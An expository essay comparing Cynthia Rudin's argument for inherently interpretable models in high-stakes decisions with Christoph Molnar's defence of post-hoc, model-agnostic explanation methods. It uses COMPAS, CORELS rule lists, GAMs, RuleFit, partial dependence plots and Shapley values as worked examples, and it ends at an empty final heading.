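# Christoph Molnar on post-hoc explanation and inherently interpretable models

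## Cynthia Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

A machine learning model is a formula that a computer derives from past cases and then applies to new ones. Banks use them to decide on loans, hospitals to flag patients at risk, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Some models are short enough to read, but others combine thousands or millions of numbers in ways that nobody can follow, and the people who rely on them still want to know the reasons for a prediction. The question is whether to train a readable model in the first place or to train any model and explain it afterwards.

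A black box is a model too complicated for a person to follow, or one whose workings its owner keeps secret. An inherently interpretable model, also called interpretable by design, has a form that its designer has restricted so that people can read how it predicts. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model produced after training, and it is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes. Many post-hoc methods are model-agnostic, meaning they need only the model's inputs and outputs and so work on any model. Two widely used ones, SHAP and LIME, are attribution methods, which split a single prediction into contributions from the model's features (its input variables, such as a person's age).

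Christoph Molnar is a statistician and self-employed author who earned his doctorate at LMU Munich in 2022 with a thesis on model-agnostic methods. He began his book *Interpretable Machine Learning: A Guide for Making Black Box Models Explainable* as a side project while working in clinical research, when he could find only scattered papers and blog posts on the subject. He announced the third edition in his newsletter, *Mindful Modeler*, in March 2025.

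Cynthia Rudin is a computer scientist at Duke University, where she directs the Interpretable Machine Learning Lab. Her views go back to an early project with Con Edison, New York City's power company, on predicting failures in the grid. She first tried a black box and found herself recommending repairs that made no sense, which she called "a disaster" when she spoke to AIhub in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026). Rudin (2018) turned that experience into a general recommendation in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in May 2019. She confines the argument mainly to decisions that can badly hurt someone, such as bail, parole, diagnosis and credit, and to finding faults in a model.

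### Why a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin uses "explanation" narrowly, to mean a second model, *g*, built to reproduce most of the behaviour of the black box, *f*. If *g* matched *f* for every possible person, the owner could discard *f* and use *g*, which people can read. The original model would in effect have been interpretable all along. So if *f* is a black box, *g* must differ from it for some people, and the explanation they receive describes a calculation that *f* did not perform.

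Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. It is wrong the other 10% of the time, and a defendant who receives one cannot be sure that theirs is correct. She concludes that nobody can trust such explanations, and that they therefore give nobody grounds to trust the black box.

That inference is a little hasty. A court that has both outputs for a defendant can see whether they agree, and can set the explanation aside if they do not. But matching outputs do not show whether the two models reached them in the same way, and here Rudin's argument is stronger. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data sets she has worked with, an explanation model could reproduce the predictions fairly well but give a false reason for them, using a rule that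 amounts to "this person will be arrested because they are black".

Rudin thinks something like this happened in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Its reporters fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, partly reconstructed the score from public data. They found that it seemed to vary with age along a curve, whereas ProPublica's analysis had assumed a straight line. Once they subtracted a curved age component, they no longer needed race to explain the scores. They could not show that COMPAS ignores race, because the company keeps the formula secret.

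An explanation can also be accurate but leave out nearly everything of interest. Rudin's example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that a neural network responded to. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. A viewer can see which parts of the photograph the network used, but not how it used them.

Rudin would address much of this by changing the vocabulary. She writes that many post-hoc methods compute useful statistics about a model's predictions, and that people should call the results "summaries of predictions" or "trends". This complaint is smaller than her title suggests, and it is compatible with Molnar's position. In *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his book, he cites her when he warns against using attribution methods to justify high-stakes decisions, but he defends other post-hoc methods.

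### The trade-off she calls a myth

Rudin's argument would be much weaker if readable models predicted badly. She calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, though many people in the field assume there is. Her claim is chiefly about structured data with meaningful features, such as tables whose columns stand for age, blood pressure or number of missed payments. She reports that on such data, after some preparation, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex methods (neural networks, boosted trees, random forests) and simple ones (logistic regression, short lists of rules). She suspects this is because many different models, some of them simple, tend to fit the same data about equally well.

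Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains for images and sound, where a single input such as a pixel means nothing by itself. She still hopes to build some interpretability into these models. Her group adds a layer to an image network so that it classifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with typical parts from the training images, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they started from, though they were harder to train.

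Rudin also objects to how people study the relation between accuracy and explainability. A well-known chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, shows accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises, but it is not based on data and its axes have no units. In real projects, the data set is also not fixed. In the Con Edison work, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a static data set, while interpreting the models and correcting the data brought larger gains. She told Quanta Magazine, in *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI’s Black Boxes*, that when one of the models depended on the number of neutral cables, the engineers immediately said this could not be right, and the cause was a flaw in the database.

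The story does not quite separate interpretable models from post-hoc explanation, since a post-hoc ranking of features might also have turned up the neutral cables. Rudin comes close to saying this herself when she describes a neural network for chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable" printed on the image, which indicated the equipment used. She remarks that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have revealed the problem.

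### COMPAS and a list of three rules

Criminal justice supplies her fullest example. COMPAS is the kind of tool that *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) describes as a threat to due process: a company's secret formula, whose inputs a defendant can hardly check. It draws on more than 130 factors, many of them from a questionnaire. Against it Rudin sets the following model, which predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

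1. If the person is aged 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) found it in data. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a team that included Rudin, designed CORELS to minimise

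(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

The constant λ is the penalty for each rule. At λ = 0.005, the value they used for this problem, an extra rule stays in only if it cuts the training error by at least half a percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS builds lists rule by rule and calculates, for each unfinished list, the lowest score any completion could reach. If that score is worse than the best found so far, CORELS discards the unfinished list and all its extensions. When nothing remains to check, the surviving list is provably the best of its kind on the training data.

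For the test, Angelino and colleagues used records ProPublica had gathered on people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 and 2014. Of 7,214 records, 6,907 had no missing data. The task was to predict whether a person would be charged with a new crime within two years of the assessment, and 46% were. They split the data into ten parts, learned a rule list from nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and they followed ProPublica in treating 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

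The rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. This gap is much smaller than the variation between test parts, which had a standard deviation of almost two points. These lists differed slightly from the one above. Their second age band ran from 21 to 22, and in some runs CORELS added a fourth rule for people aged 23 to 25.

Neither tool is good, given that predicting "no" for everybody would have been right about 54% of the time. The comparison does show, for one county and with the ten-point score reduced to a yes or no, that the long questionnaire gave no measurable gain in accuracy over age, sex and a count of priors. It is weaker evidence about complicated models, because COMPAS is not one. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. The same experiment also tested more complex methods,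 including random forests and support vector machines, and the team again found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. They ran most of these methods at default settings, on ages already grouped into bands, so a determined analyst might have got slightly better results.

The short list is no fairer than COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, since both wrongly flag black defendants more often than white ones. But anyone can see that the list uses age and prior crimes, which are a likely cause of the gap. Black defendants in the Broward data were younger on average and had longer records, with an average of 4.4 crimes compared with 2.6 for white defendants. People can then argue about whether a court should use age and priors at all.

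The secrecy of COMPAS and the length of its survey also do practical harm. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to factor that in themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know the score leaves it out. She also calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all surveys will contain a mistake (with 130 independent entries, the figure is about 73%). Slides for *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a talk by Rudin, Barnett and colleagues, give the example of Glenn Rodriguez, who was refused parole because of a miscalculated score.

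### Two proposals for the law

In Rudin's reading, European data protection law requires at most an explanation of an automated decision, and doesn't make clear whether the explanation must be accurate. She proposes two rules that would require more.

The first would ban deploying black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Companies that sell black boxes would be held accountable if someone produced an equally accurate transparent model, and Rudin suggests treating such a sale as a form of false advertising. To keep developers interested, a public body or charity could pay a lump sum for an interpretable model and release it to everyone. She warns that too broad a ban could drive companies out of areas where machine learning would do some good.

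The second, weaker rule would require an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The organisation could still use the black box, but it would have to try interpretable methods first, and outsiders could judge whether the gain in accuracy justified the loss of clarity.

The ban's effect depends on what "the same level" means. According to the slides, the best black box in a 2018 competition on credit data from the scoring company FICO was 73% accurate, and a later decision tree with seven end points was 72% accurate. If "the same level" means equal accuracy, the ban would allow the black box because of that one percentage point. The reporting duty is more workable because it would present both figures and let people choose.

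### What she concedes, and what has changed since

Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models are hard to build. Restricting a model's form makes training a much harder computational problem, and in the worst case an intractable one. CORELS needed new theorems and custom software to solve its version of the problem for Broward County in under a minute. An expert in the field must also decide what "readable" means there and prepare suitable features, and many organisations employ nobody with that training. She thinks the effort is worthwhile where a flawed model could keep someone in prison for years. She sees only policy as a way around the commercial obstacle, which is that a company can charge for every use of a secret score, while hardly anyone will pay for three rules that fit on a card. She accepts that some high-stakes task may need a black box, but says she has never encountered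 such a task.

Her later work keeps the core of the claim. *Interpretable machine learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of ten "grand challenges" first posted in 2021, sets out general principles for the field. As restated in the slides, these principles are that accuracy against interpretability is "in general, a false dichotomy" and that high-stakes decisions should be made with interpretable models "if possible". They also distinguish tables from raw data more sharply than the 2019 paper did, and add that a readable model may give people good reason to distrust it.

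In an April 2026 keynote at an analytics conference, which INFORMS reported in *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), Rudin argued that noise favours simple models. Two people with identical records may behave differently, so no model can predict either perfectly, and the extra detail in a complex model mostly fits chance. She told AIhub that she and her collaborators had now proved, under very general conditions, that simple models perform as well as complex ones when the data are noisy. This strengthens her claim about loans, reoffending and much of medicine, but it gives less support for using simple models on tasks with little noise, such as recognising a dog in a clear photograph.

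Rudin's view of where black boxes are acceptable has shifted somewhat. She has long accepted them in advertising, and in the 2026 interview she also accepted them where a person can check and correct the output, as when software outlines organs on a medical scan. But she told Quanta Magazine that ChatGPT had changed her mind about low-stakes uses, because a language model that nobody can interpret is harder to control and more likely to help spread misinformation. As of August 2026, she held that "we currently have no idea" how to make large language models interpretable, since nobody has worked out what interpretability would mean for them.

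## How Molnar assesses linear models, trees, RuleFit and additive models

Rudin's advice depends on the readable models available to replace a black box. Molnar covers six basic kinds in the third edition of his book: linear regression, logistic regression, extensions of the linear model, decision trees, decision rules and RuleFit. He recommends them for several purposes, but he doubts that a person can understand any but the simplest of them as a whole, and he thinks the restrictions that make them readable can reduce their accuracy.

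### Linear models and their extensions

A linear regression model predicts a number as a weighted sum of the features. Molnar, in *Linear Regression*, a text from an earlier edition, gives this as the reason it is easy to interpret:

prediction = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

The x's are the feature values, and the β's are weights. The training algorithm usually picks the weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predictions and actual outcomes. β₀ is the prediction when every feature is zero. Each other weight is the change in the prediction when its feature rises by one unit and the other features stay fixed. Molnar's recurring example is a model of daily bike rentals in which humidity has a weight of −21.7, so each extra percentage point of humidity lowers the predicted total by about 22 bikes, in any season and at any temperature.

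In *GLM, GAM and more*, a chapter of the third edition, Molnar calls the formula a "corset" and describes three ways in which real data fail to fit it. One is that the outcome may have the wrong shape. A linear model can predict a negative number of cups of coffee or a probability above 1. Generalized linear models (GLMs) keep the weighted sum but connect it to the expected outcome through a further function. Logistic regression, the GLM for yes-or-no outcomes, uses

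probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ))),

which always lies between 0 and 1.

The weights of a generalized linear model (GLM) are harder to interpret than those of an ordinary linear model. Molnar simulates 200 days of coffee drinking and fits a GLM that predicts the logarithm of the expected number of cups. The weight for a workday is 0.98, and the reader has to compute exp(0.98) to learn that the model predicts about 2.66 times as many cups on a workday as on an otherwise identical day off. In logistic regression, the same step gives a multiplier for the odds. Finding the effect on the probability takes another calculation, which Molnar says in *Methods Overview* can "definitely" count as a post-hoc method.

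The second problem is interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. The analyst can add a column that multiplies the two features. When Molnar does so for temperature and workdays, temperature has a weight of 74.5 and the combined column has a weight of −34.4. The two weights have to be added for workdays, so each extra degree brings about 40 more bike rentals on a workday, compared with about 75 on a day off. An untrained reader might see the negative weight and conclude that warm weather reduces rentals on workdays. At 0 °C the model predicts 777 more rentals on a workday than on a day off, but this gap shrinks as the temperature rises, and above a point just under 23 °C the model predicts more rentals on days off. A linear model without the combined column could not represent that reversal, because it keeps the gap between workdays and days off the same at every temperature.

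Curved relationships are the third problem. More people cycle as the weather warms up, but only to a point. A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each weight with a curve:

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here g is a link function, as in a GLM, and each f is a curve that the algorithm learns from the data. Each curve is a weighted sum of simpler curves called basis functions. A penalty keeps the weights small so that the curve does not fit every random variation in the data. The analyst chooses the strength of the penalty by checking predictions on data held back from training.

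In Molnar's example, four basis functions for temperature get weights of about −922, −741, 2,333 and 611. At 30 °C the functions have the values −1, −0.7, −0.8 and 1.7. Multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results gives a prediction roughly 600 bikes above the average. This calculation is an impractical way to read the model, so people read the finished curve, which shows, for instance, that the model predicts 3,000 fewer bikes than average at 0 °C.

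Molnar values these extensions because they offer a smooth path from simple to flexible models and because statisticians have decades of experience with them. They also provide confidence intervals and significance tests, which are valid if the model's assumptions hold. But he notes that most of the extensions make the model less interpretable. The further people move from plain linear regression, he says, the more they may need model-agnostic tools such as the partial dependence plot, which shows how the average prediction changes as one feature is set to different values. So he would use post-hoc methods even on some models that Rudin would count as interpretable.

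### Trees and rules

Decision trees handle interactions and curves without extra columns. Molnar, in *Decision trees*, again from an earlier edition, presents them as the remedy where linear and logistic regression fail for those reasons. The algorithm splits the training data at a cutoff value of some feature, then splits each part again, and so on. Every end node corresponds to a region of possible cases, and the tree makes the same prediction for everyone in that region, usually the average outcome of the training cases there. Molnar (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning*, his doctoral thesis, writes this as a sum:

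prediction = c₁·I(x in R₁) + c₂·I(x in R₂) + … + c_M·I(x in R_M)

R₁ to R_M are the regions and c₁ to c_M are their constant predictions. I(…) equals 1 if the case lies in the region and 0 otherwise. The regions never overlap, so exactly one term applies to each case. To explain a prediction, a person follows the path from the top of the tree and joins the conditions with "and". For example, if it is a day off, and the temperature is above 20 °C, and it is dry, the tree predicts 6,000 bikes.

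Trees are readable only when they are small. A binary tree of depth *d* can have up to 2^*d* end nodes, which is 8 at depth 3 and 1,024 at depth 10. Explaining a single prediction from the larger tree still takes at most ten conditions, but the tree can have too many end nodes for anyone to take in as a whole.

Trees can also change a lot when the data change slightly. Slides for *Introduction to Machine Learning*, a course at LMU Munich, compare two trees that classify cases as benign or malignant, the second fitted to the same data with one observation removed. The trees look very different but disagree on only 17 of 698 cases (2.4%). The instability therefore matters less to someone who wants an accurate classification than to someone who reads the tree to learn which features are important.

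Molnar treats trees as a special case of decision rules, which are if-then statements. In an ordered list, such as the one CORELS found for Broward County, a case gets its prediction from the first rule that fits. In an unordered set, several rules may fit at once and disagree, so the designer also has to specify how to settle conflicts, for instance by a vote. Molnar says in *Methods Overview* that people can still inspect individual rules when a list is huge. They can, but a rule taken out of an ordered list is easy to misread. The third Broward rule, on people with more than three prior offences, applies only to those the first two rules did not cover, and a rule late in a huge list would have hundreds of such exceptions.

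### RuleFit and its overlapping rules

RuleFit combines rules with a linear model. The algorithm first trains many trees and turns the paths through them into rules. It discards the trees' predictions and keeps only the conditions. Each rule then becomes a new feature, with the value 1 for cases that meet all its conditions and 0 for the rest. Finally, the algorithm fits a linear model to the original features and the rules together:

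prediction = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ + α₁r₁(x) + … + α_K r_K(x)

The r's are the rules and the α's are their weights. Trees can produce thousands of rules, so RuleFit uses the Lasso, a form of linear regression that adds a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the weights. The penalty reduces many weights to exactly zero, which removes those rules and features from the model. The Alan Turing Institute, which lists a RuleFit package by Molnar, describes the result as a balance between interpretability and predictive power. To predict which customers will leave, one of its example rules checks whether a customer has a contract shorter than 12 months and more than five support calls.

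Rules from different trees often overlap, and this makes the weights hard to read. Suppose that RuleFit produced this (invented) model of daily bike rentals:

prediction = 2,000 + 50 × temperature + 600 × r₁ + 400 × r₂ − 300 × r₃

- r₁ is 1 if the temperature is above 15 °C.
- r₂ is 1 if the temperature is above 20 °C and it is a day off.
- r₃ is 1 if the temperature is above 20 °C and humidity is above 80%.

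The weight of 50 looks like the effect of one degree. But temperature also appears in all three rules, so the effect of warming from 14 °C to 22 °C depends on the kind of day:

| Kind of day | Prediction at 14 °C | Prediction at 22 °C | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry workday | 2,700 | 3,700 | +1,000 |
| Dry day off | 2,700 | 4,100 | +1,400 |
| Humid workday | 2,700 | 3,400 | +700 |
| Humid day off | 2,700 | 3,800 | +1,100 |

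Eight degrees at 50 bikes each would give 400, which is wrong in every row. The 600 for r₁ is no easier to interpret. It is usually read as the effect of switching r₁ on while everything else stays fixed. But on a day off at 22 °C, r₁ cannot be 0 while r₂ is 1, because any day above 20 °C is also above 15 °C. A patient reader can work this out with three rules, but with forty they would do better to plot the predictions, which is a post-hoc method.

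### How much of a model people can read

Molnar prefers to ask how much of a model is interpretable, and in *Methods Overview* he distinguishes three levels. At the first level, a person can understand the entire model. He thinks this applies, "if at all", only to the simplest models, such as a very short tree or a linear regression with very few features. At the second, a person can understand parts of the model, such as single coefficients in a regression with hundreds of features. At the third, a person can understand individual predictions. His hypothetical example is an image classifier that returns the most common label among the most similar pictures in its training data. Showing those pictures is enough to explain a prediction.

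A GAM with thirty features belongs at the second level, since people can study each curve but cannot keep all thirty in mind. The tree with a thousand end nodes is interpretable mainly at the third level. RuleFit also does better at the third level than at the second, because for any one day a person can list the rules that apply and add up their weights, even if no weight means much on its own.

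Rudin's examples call for different levels of interpretability. A defendant who wants to contest a prediction needs the third level, the conditions that led to their own result. People who want to know whether a score uses race need to check every part of it. A model can therefore be interpretable enough for an appeal but too large for an audit, and a law that only required "interpretable" models would not specify which level they must meet.

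The models also can't be ranked on a common scale. Molnar points out in his thesis that one can compare two trees by depth, but can't use size to determine whether a tree is more interpretable than a linear model. Interpretability depends on the reader too, since someone trained in regression will get more from a table of coefficients than someone who has never seen one.

Despite these reservations, Molnar thinks inherently interpretable models serve several purposes well. They are usually easier to debug and improve because people can see how they work. They are good for justifying decisions because they often show faithfully how a prediction was made. They are also easier to check against expert knowledge, and some, such as logistic regression, are already established in fields like medicine. He is less sure that they help people learn about the world, because this requires the model's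 form to match reality.

His thesis mentions a model that predicted *better* outcomes for pneumonia patients who had asthma. The association was not causal, and the model's accuracy on test data might not have revealed a problem, but a doctor who saw a negative weight for asthma would question it immediately.

### What a restricted form costs

The thesis also explains why a readable form can reduce accuracy. A training algorithm searches a set of possible models for the one that fits best, and restricting the form can exclude the best models from that set. Molnar gives the examples of a purely linear model, which fails when features interact, and a tree, which has difficulty reproducing a linear relationship.

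To see how serious the second problem is, suppose the outcome rises in a straight line with one feature. A tree has to approximate the line with steps, one per end node. With eight equal steps (depth 3), its predictions are off by up to a sixteenth of the total range, and halving that error takes twice as many end nodes. If the outcome is the sum of two such features, the tree needs 64 end nodes for the same precision. A linear model would represent either relationship exactly, with one weight per feature.

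In slides on *Extensions of Linear Regression Models* from a course on interpretable machine learning, adding interactions to a simple linear model of bike data raised adjusted R² from 0.84 to 0.93. Adjusted R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for, corrected for the number of weights. It describes the fit to the training data, so the gain on new days could be smaller. The model with interactions is still linear, so the simple model's poorer fit is partly avoidable without giving up linear models, though there are more weights to read.

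Molnar's argument shows that a restriction can never improve the best possible fit to the training data, but not that a restricted model predicts new data worse. Rudin's argument about noise is a reason to doubt that it always does. How often the restriction hurts in practice is an empirical question. Molnar reports in *GLM, GAM and more* that random forests and boosted trees, which combine many trees, in many cases outperform even the most sophisticated linear models. He bases this partly on his own experience and partly on the winning entries on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions.

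This is weaker evidence against Rudin than it sounds. The best score wins a competition however small the margin, so the list of winners doesn't show whether a readable model would have lost by a fraction of a point or by ten points. Rudin's claim that the difference is often insignificant could be true even if black boxes won every contest.

### Whether the selection is fair to Rudin

Rudin's case relies heavily on recent algorithms that search for the best model of a readable form. In *Methods Overview*, Molnar mentions newer designs only in a short list. It includes ProtoViT, a 2024 neural network that classifies an image by a weighted sum of its similarities to typical training images and parts of them. It also includes a 2024 method for making boosted trees interpretable. Boosting adds up many trees. If each tree has only one split, it uses only one feature, so the sum can be regrouped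 into one stepped curve per feature, much like a GAM. The 2024 method allows slightly deeper trees, sorts their contributions into effects of single features and interactions, and prunes them. The list also includes GAMs that detect interactions automatically and add terms for pairs of features to the usual curves.

Molnar says he concentrated on the basic approaches because he could not include every one, which is a reasonable choice for an introduction. The book's *References* also include several papers Rudin co-authored, among them the one on ProtoViT and a 2015 paper on using rules to predict strokes.

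Basic models are a poor test of Rudin's claim, though. A readable model can lose accuracy because its form is too restrictive, or because the algorithm did not find the best model of that form. Standard tree algorithms are prone to the second kind of loss because they choose one split at a time and never revise it. Provably optimal methods such as CORELS avoid it. Better search cannot remove the first kind, because even a perfectly optimised tree approximates a straight line with steps. Molnar's argument about restricted forms therefore applies to Rudin's models as well, but the disappointing accuracy of an ordinary decision tree is weak evidence about how accurate hers are.

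The distinction would matter under Rudin's proposed reporting duty. A company could comply by trying only logistic regression and a standard decision tree, and still miss a readable model good enough to replace its black box.

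## Molnar's defence of explaining a model after training

When a decision tree performs poorly, Rudin would search for a better model that is still readable. Molnar would also let people train whatever model predicts best and examine it afterwards. In *Interpreting Machine Learning Models With SHAP*, Molnar (2023) discusses her advice to use only interpretable models when the stakes are high. He objects that "interpretable" has no agreed meaning and that the most accurate models are often unreadable. He names boosted trees, the transformers that process text and the convolutional networks that classify images. Avoiding them could mean lost sales or missed cases of sepsis. His solution is to use model-agnostic methods.

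The first problem doesn't favour either side, because "explanation" is just as vague. On the second, Molnar and Rudin disagree mainly about tabular data, where Rudin thinks interpretable models are usually as accurate as black-box models.

### Swapping the model or the method

Molnar's main argument for model-agnostic methods is modularity, which means that an analyst can change the model or the explanation method without changing the other. An analyst who uses partial dependence plots (PDPs) can replace the model and draw the same plots for the new one, or keep the model and choose a different plot. By contrast, reading the coefficients of a linear model is a skill that doesn't carry over to a list of rules. Modularity also lets analysts compare different kinds of model. Molnar points out in his thesis that they can't compare the coefficients of a logistic regression with the splits of a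 decision tree, but they can compute how much each model relies on each feature and compare those results.

Molnar also bases an argument on automation in *The Future of Interpretability*, a chapter he kept in the third edition of his book. Software already trains many models and picks the best. If an interpretation method is model-agnostic, meaning it works on any model, the software can also produce the plots and rankings, though people still have to interpret them. He therefore expects model-agnostic methods to become dominant in the long term, while interpretable models "will also have a place". He presents this as speculation.

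These are good reasons to expect people to use the methods, but they aren't evidence that the results are right. Automation may also make errors harder to notice. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, warn that the methods can produce a seemingly meaningful description with no sign that anything is wrong. In one simulation, they trained boosted trees to predict a random outcome from 20 random features. SHAP showed that the model relied on several of the features. A second method, which measures how much each feature helps on new data, found all of them irrelevant. Both results were correct, because the model used the features but they didn't improve its predictions on new data. Someone who received only the SHAP ranking from an automated tool might wrongly conclude that the features were related to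 the outcome.

The methods can still catch mistakes. In an interview with the podcast DataTalks.Club, Molnar described a competition to forecast the volume of water in rivers. His prediction error suddenly dropped a lot, which made him suspicious. One feature was high in a SHAP ranking, and it turned out to be a version of the quantity he was trying to predict. He admitted that he could have found the bug by checking the column names, but that is tedious with many features.

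### Four steps for probing any model

Molnar and his colleagues noticed that most model-agnostic methods follow the same recipe, which they call SIPA, for sampling, intervention, prediction and aggregation. Suppose a model has two features and computes f = 10 + 2a − 3b, and the data have two rows, (a, b) = (3, 0) and (5, 2). To find the height of the PDP for *a* at the value 6, the analyst does the following:

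1. Sample some data. Here both rows are used.
2. Intervene by setting *a* to 6 in every row, which gives (6, 0) and (6, 2).
3. Ask the model for its predictions, which are 22 and 16.
4. Aggregate them. The average is 19.

In general, for a feature with value *v* and *n* rows of data,

PDP(v) = (1/n) × [f(v, other features of row 1) + … + f(v, other features of row n)]

Repeating the calculation for other values of *a* gives the line 7 + 2a, whose slope is the weight of *a* in the formula. The procedure never uses the formula, so it works equally well on a model that nobody can read. In *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, Molnar applies it to a random forest that predicts bike rentals. The curve rises with temperature up to about 20 °C, flattens, and drops slightly around 30 °C.

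Permutation feature importance (PFI) uses a different intervention and a different aggregation. The analyst shuffles one feature's values among the rows, which breaks its connection with the outcome, and measures how much worse the model predicts:

PFI = average error after shuffling − average error before

Suppose the model correctly predicts the outcomes for the two rows, 16 and 14. Swapping the two values of *a* gives the rows (5, 0) and (3, 2), with predictions of 20 and 10. Each prediction is off by 4, so the PFI of *a* is 4 if error means the absolute difference. Swapping the values of *b* instead puts each prediction off by 6, so by this measure the model depends more on *b* than on *a*. With real data, the analyst repeats the shuffling several times and averages the results, because the result of a single shuffle depends on chance.

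### The reply to Rudin in his thesis

Molnar answers Rudin in the introduction to his thesis. Her critique, he writes, "centers on choice of model" and is not an argument against model-agnostic methods as such. People who follow her advice can still use these methods and may learn something from them. His example is a rule list, which doesn't show the average effect of a feature. The three rules for Broward County mention age twice, but they don't show how many more people the list would flag if everyone were 19 instead of 30. A PDP for age would show this, given the sex and prior offences of the people in the data.

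In the pitfalls paper, Molnar and colleagues describe Rudin differently, as someone who "argues against model-agnostic techniques in favor of inherently interpretable models". The thesis's description is closer to what she wrote, since she objects more to calling the methods' results explanations than to the methods themselves.

Molnar's reply counters the second half of her paper's full title, "Use Interpretable Models Instead", because post-hoc methods can also be applied to interpretable models. It doesn't answer her argument that a separate explanation of a black box must be unfaithful somewhere. Applying a partial dependence plot to a rule list is safe largely because the plot can be checked against the rules, whereas a plot of a black box can be checked only by probing the model further.

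Molnar could give a better answer. Rudin's argument concerns a second model built to imitate the first, and a partial dependence plot doesn't imitate anything. The 19 in the example is the exact average of two real outputs. Her argument applies much more clearly to LIME, because it fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour around one prediction.

But an exact average can still mislead. In another simulation in the pitfalls paper, the outcome follows this rule, apart from some random noise:

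outcome = 3X₁ − 6X₂ + 12X₂ (the last term only if X₃ is zero or more)

Raising X₂ by one unit lowers the outcome by 6 when X₃ is negative and raises it by 6 otherwise. The three features vary independently between −1 and 1, so the two effects cancel on average. Molnar and colleagues trained a random forest on 1,000 such cases, and the partial dependence plot for X₂ was almost flat. Anyone who saw only that plot would think X₂ hardly mattered, although it strongly affects the outcome in every case. They recommend plotting a separate curve for each case, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, alongside the average. The ICE curves for X₂ rise for some cases and fall for others. This fixes the example, but the analyst has to know to look, whereas anyone who could read the rule would see at once that the effect of X₂ depends on X₃.

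Molnar's case is stronger than the thesis makes it when a hospital is already using a black box, because refusing to explain the model won't stop the staff from explaining it to themselves. In his SHAP book, Molnar retells the story of Sepsis Watch, a neural network at Duke University's hospitals that warned of sepsis without giving reasons. Doctors asked the nurses why a patient who looked well had a high score, and the nurses felt obliged to come up with an answer. One assumed that the network was picking up certain words in the medical record, though nobody had trained it on text. Rudin could reply that the hospital should have used a readable model from the start. But until the hospital switches to one, even a partial account of the network might be better than a guess.

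### How far the two categories blur

Molnar also questions whether the two approaches are separate. Some people reserve "interpretable" for models that are readable from the start and "explainable" for methods applied afterwards. In the DataTalks.Club interview, about a year after he finished his doctorate, Molnar said he didn't think this was a good distinction, "because the boundaries between the two are not super clear". He prefers the word "interpretation" because he thinks you have to understand something deeply to explain it. Rudin has a similar complaint about the word "explanation".

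His best example, in *Methods Overview*, concerns Shapley values, which SHAP computes. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payout fairly among players. In machine learning, the features are the players, and the payout is the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the prediction when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the features' values could become known.

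The model from before predicts 16 for the case (6, 2). If neither value is known, the best available estimate of that prediction is 15, the average prediction for the two data rows. If only *a* = 6 is known, the best estimate is the PDP value, 19. If only *b* = 2 is known, the same kind of averaging gives 12.

| Order in which the values become known | Change due to *a* | Change due to *b* |
|---|---|---|
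| *a*, then *b* | 15 → 19, or +4 | 19 → 16, or −3 |
| *b*, then *a* | 12 → 16, or +4 | 15 → 12, or −3 |

The Shapley values are therefore +4 and −3, and adding them to the average prediction of 15 gives the prediction of 16. For a linear model, a quicker way to calculate them is to subtract each feature's average from its value and multiply the result by the feature's weight. The average of *a* is 4 and the average of *b* is 1, so the effects are 2 × (6 − 4) = +4 and −3 × (2 − 1) = −3. Statisticians who report the centred effects of a linear regression are therefore reporting Shapley values, which most people regard as a post-hoc method for black boxes.

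The border is also unclear for complex models. Molnar's thesis notes that people can interpret some parts of them, for instance by finding the images that most strongly activate a neuron in a network. He advises accepting the unclear border and mixing approaches.

Molnar is right about the methods, but this doesn't much weaken Rudin's argument, because her distinction is between models. Anyone can verify the +4 by hand using the formula for *f*. If *f* were a random forest, the same procedure would still return two numbers that add up correctly, but a reader could not check them by hand or see what they leave out. With interactions, the two rows of the table would generally differ, and the Shapley value would average them.

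### Why he makes an exception for SHAP and LIME

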